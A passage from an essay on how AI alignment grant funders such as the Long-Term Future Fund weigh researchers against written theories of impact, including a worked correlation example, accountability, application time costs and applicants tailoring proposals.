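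This case supports the critics' view that a good researcher can deserve funding even if their research direction is unconvincing. It doesn't support leaving the reasons for a grant unwritten, because Habryka publicly explained what he doubted, what he endorsed and whose opinions he had sought, so readers can disagree with any of those points.

The fund's managers also give a lot of weight to the applicants themselves. They describe a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a top university with a project they don't find especially compelling, sometimes one that only the applicant's mentor is excited about. Signs of dedication, talent or a stronger track record can then tip the decision. By contrast, the *Opportunity seed funding call* from ARIA, a British research agency seeking mathematics to make AI safe, puts an applicant's idea and motivation ahead of the CV. Neither funder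 has published results that would show which approach picks better alignment projects.

A funder can combine a manager's intuition with written reasons. Suppose that the manager's intuition and a careful reading of the theory of impact each correlate with value at 0.2, and with each other at 0.3. Their average then correlates with value at 0.4 / √2.6 = 0.25, so choosing the top 10% of projects by the average gains 0.44 standard deviations of value, compared with 0.35 using either alone. Using both is better than using either alone as long as each contains some information that the other lacks. If the theory of impact contained no information, averaging it in would lower the correlation from 0.2 to about 0.14, which is the critics' best argument for ignoring it. A funder that suspected this could give the theory of impact less weight instead of ignoring it.

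The fourth step also rules out less than it seems to, because none of the funders described here says that it rejects every applicant who lacks a clear theory of impact. The governance call comes closest, since its staff consider theory of change first, but they weigh it with other criteria. People still disagree about how much a vague or unconvincing account should count against an otherwise promising researcher.

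### What written reasons do besides predict

Written reasons can be useful even if they predict nothing. Sempere's review was possible largely because the Long-Term Future Fund had begun to publish informative explanations of its grants. The fund's first two rounds had none, and Sempere started with the later ones. The explanations gave the funder's reasons rather than the applicants', but both kinds record what people expected, and without that record nobody can tell whether a project fell short. When auditors examined NIH grants that institutes had funded out of order, about a third of the files contained little or no reasoning, so outsiders had no basis for judging whether those exceptions were wise.

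Accountability matters more when a few people decide. A handful of managers may control much of the money available to an unusual alignment project, and they may know the applicants personally. If they write down why they expect a project to help, donors, other funders and rejected applicants can challenge their reasons. This does not prevent favoritism, since anyone can write a respectable reason for funding a friend, but it makes a pattern of bad reasons easier to see.

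Writing a theory of impact also takes little time relative to the money these funders distribute. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, an unofficial guide by a guest manager at a sister fund, gives the intended time for an application as under two hours, not counting the time needed to think of the project. At two hours each, the 878 applications of 2022–23 would have taken about 1,750 hours, roughly one person's working year, to distribute $9.1 million, and the theory of impact is only part of that work. An R01 application is much longer.

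The more serious problem is that applicants may change their projects to fit the story they think funders want. The Long-Term Future Fund asks people not to tailor their applications to its published examples, because it thinks a project is more likely to succeed when the applicant is personally interested in it. But a researcher who needs the money may tailor an application anyway. The funder would then receive better-sounding accounts of work the applicant cares about less, and would learn less from them about how the researcher chooses problems. A funder can weaken this incentive by letting applicants write that they don't yet know how their work will help, and by sometimes funding applicants who say this.
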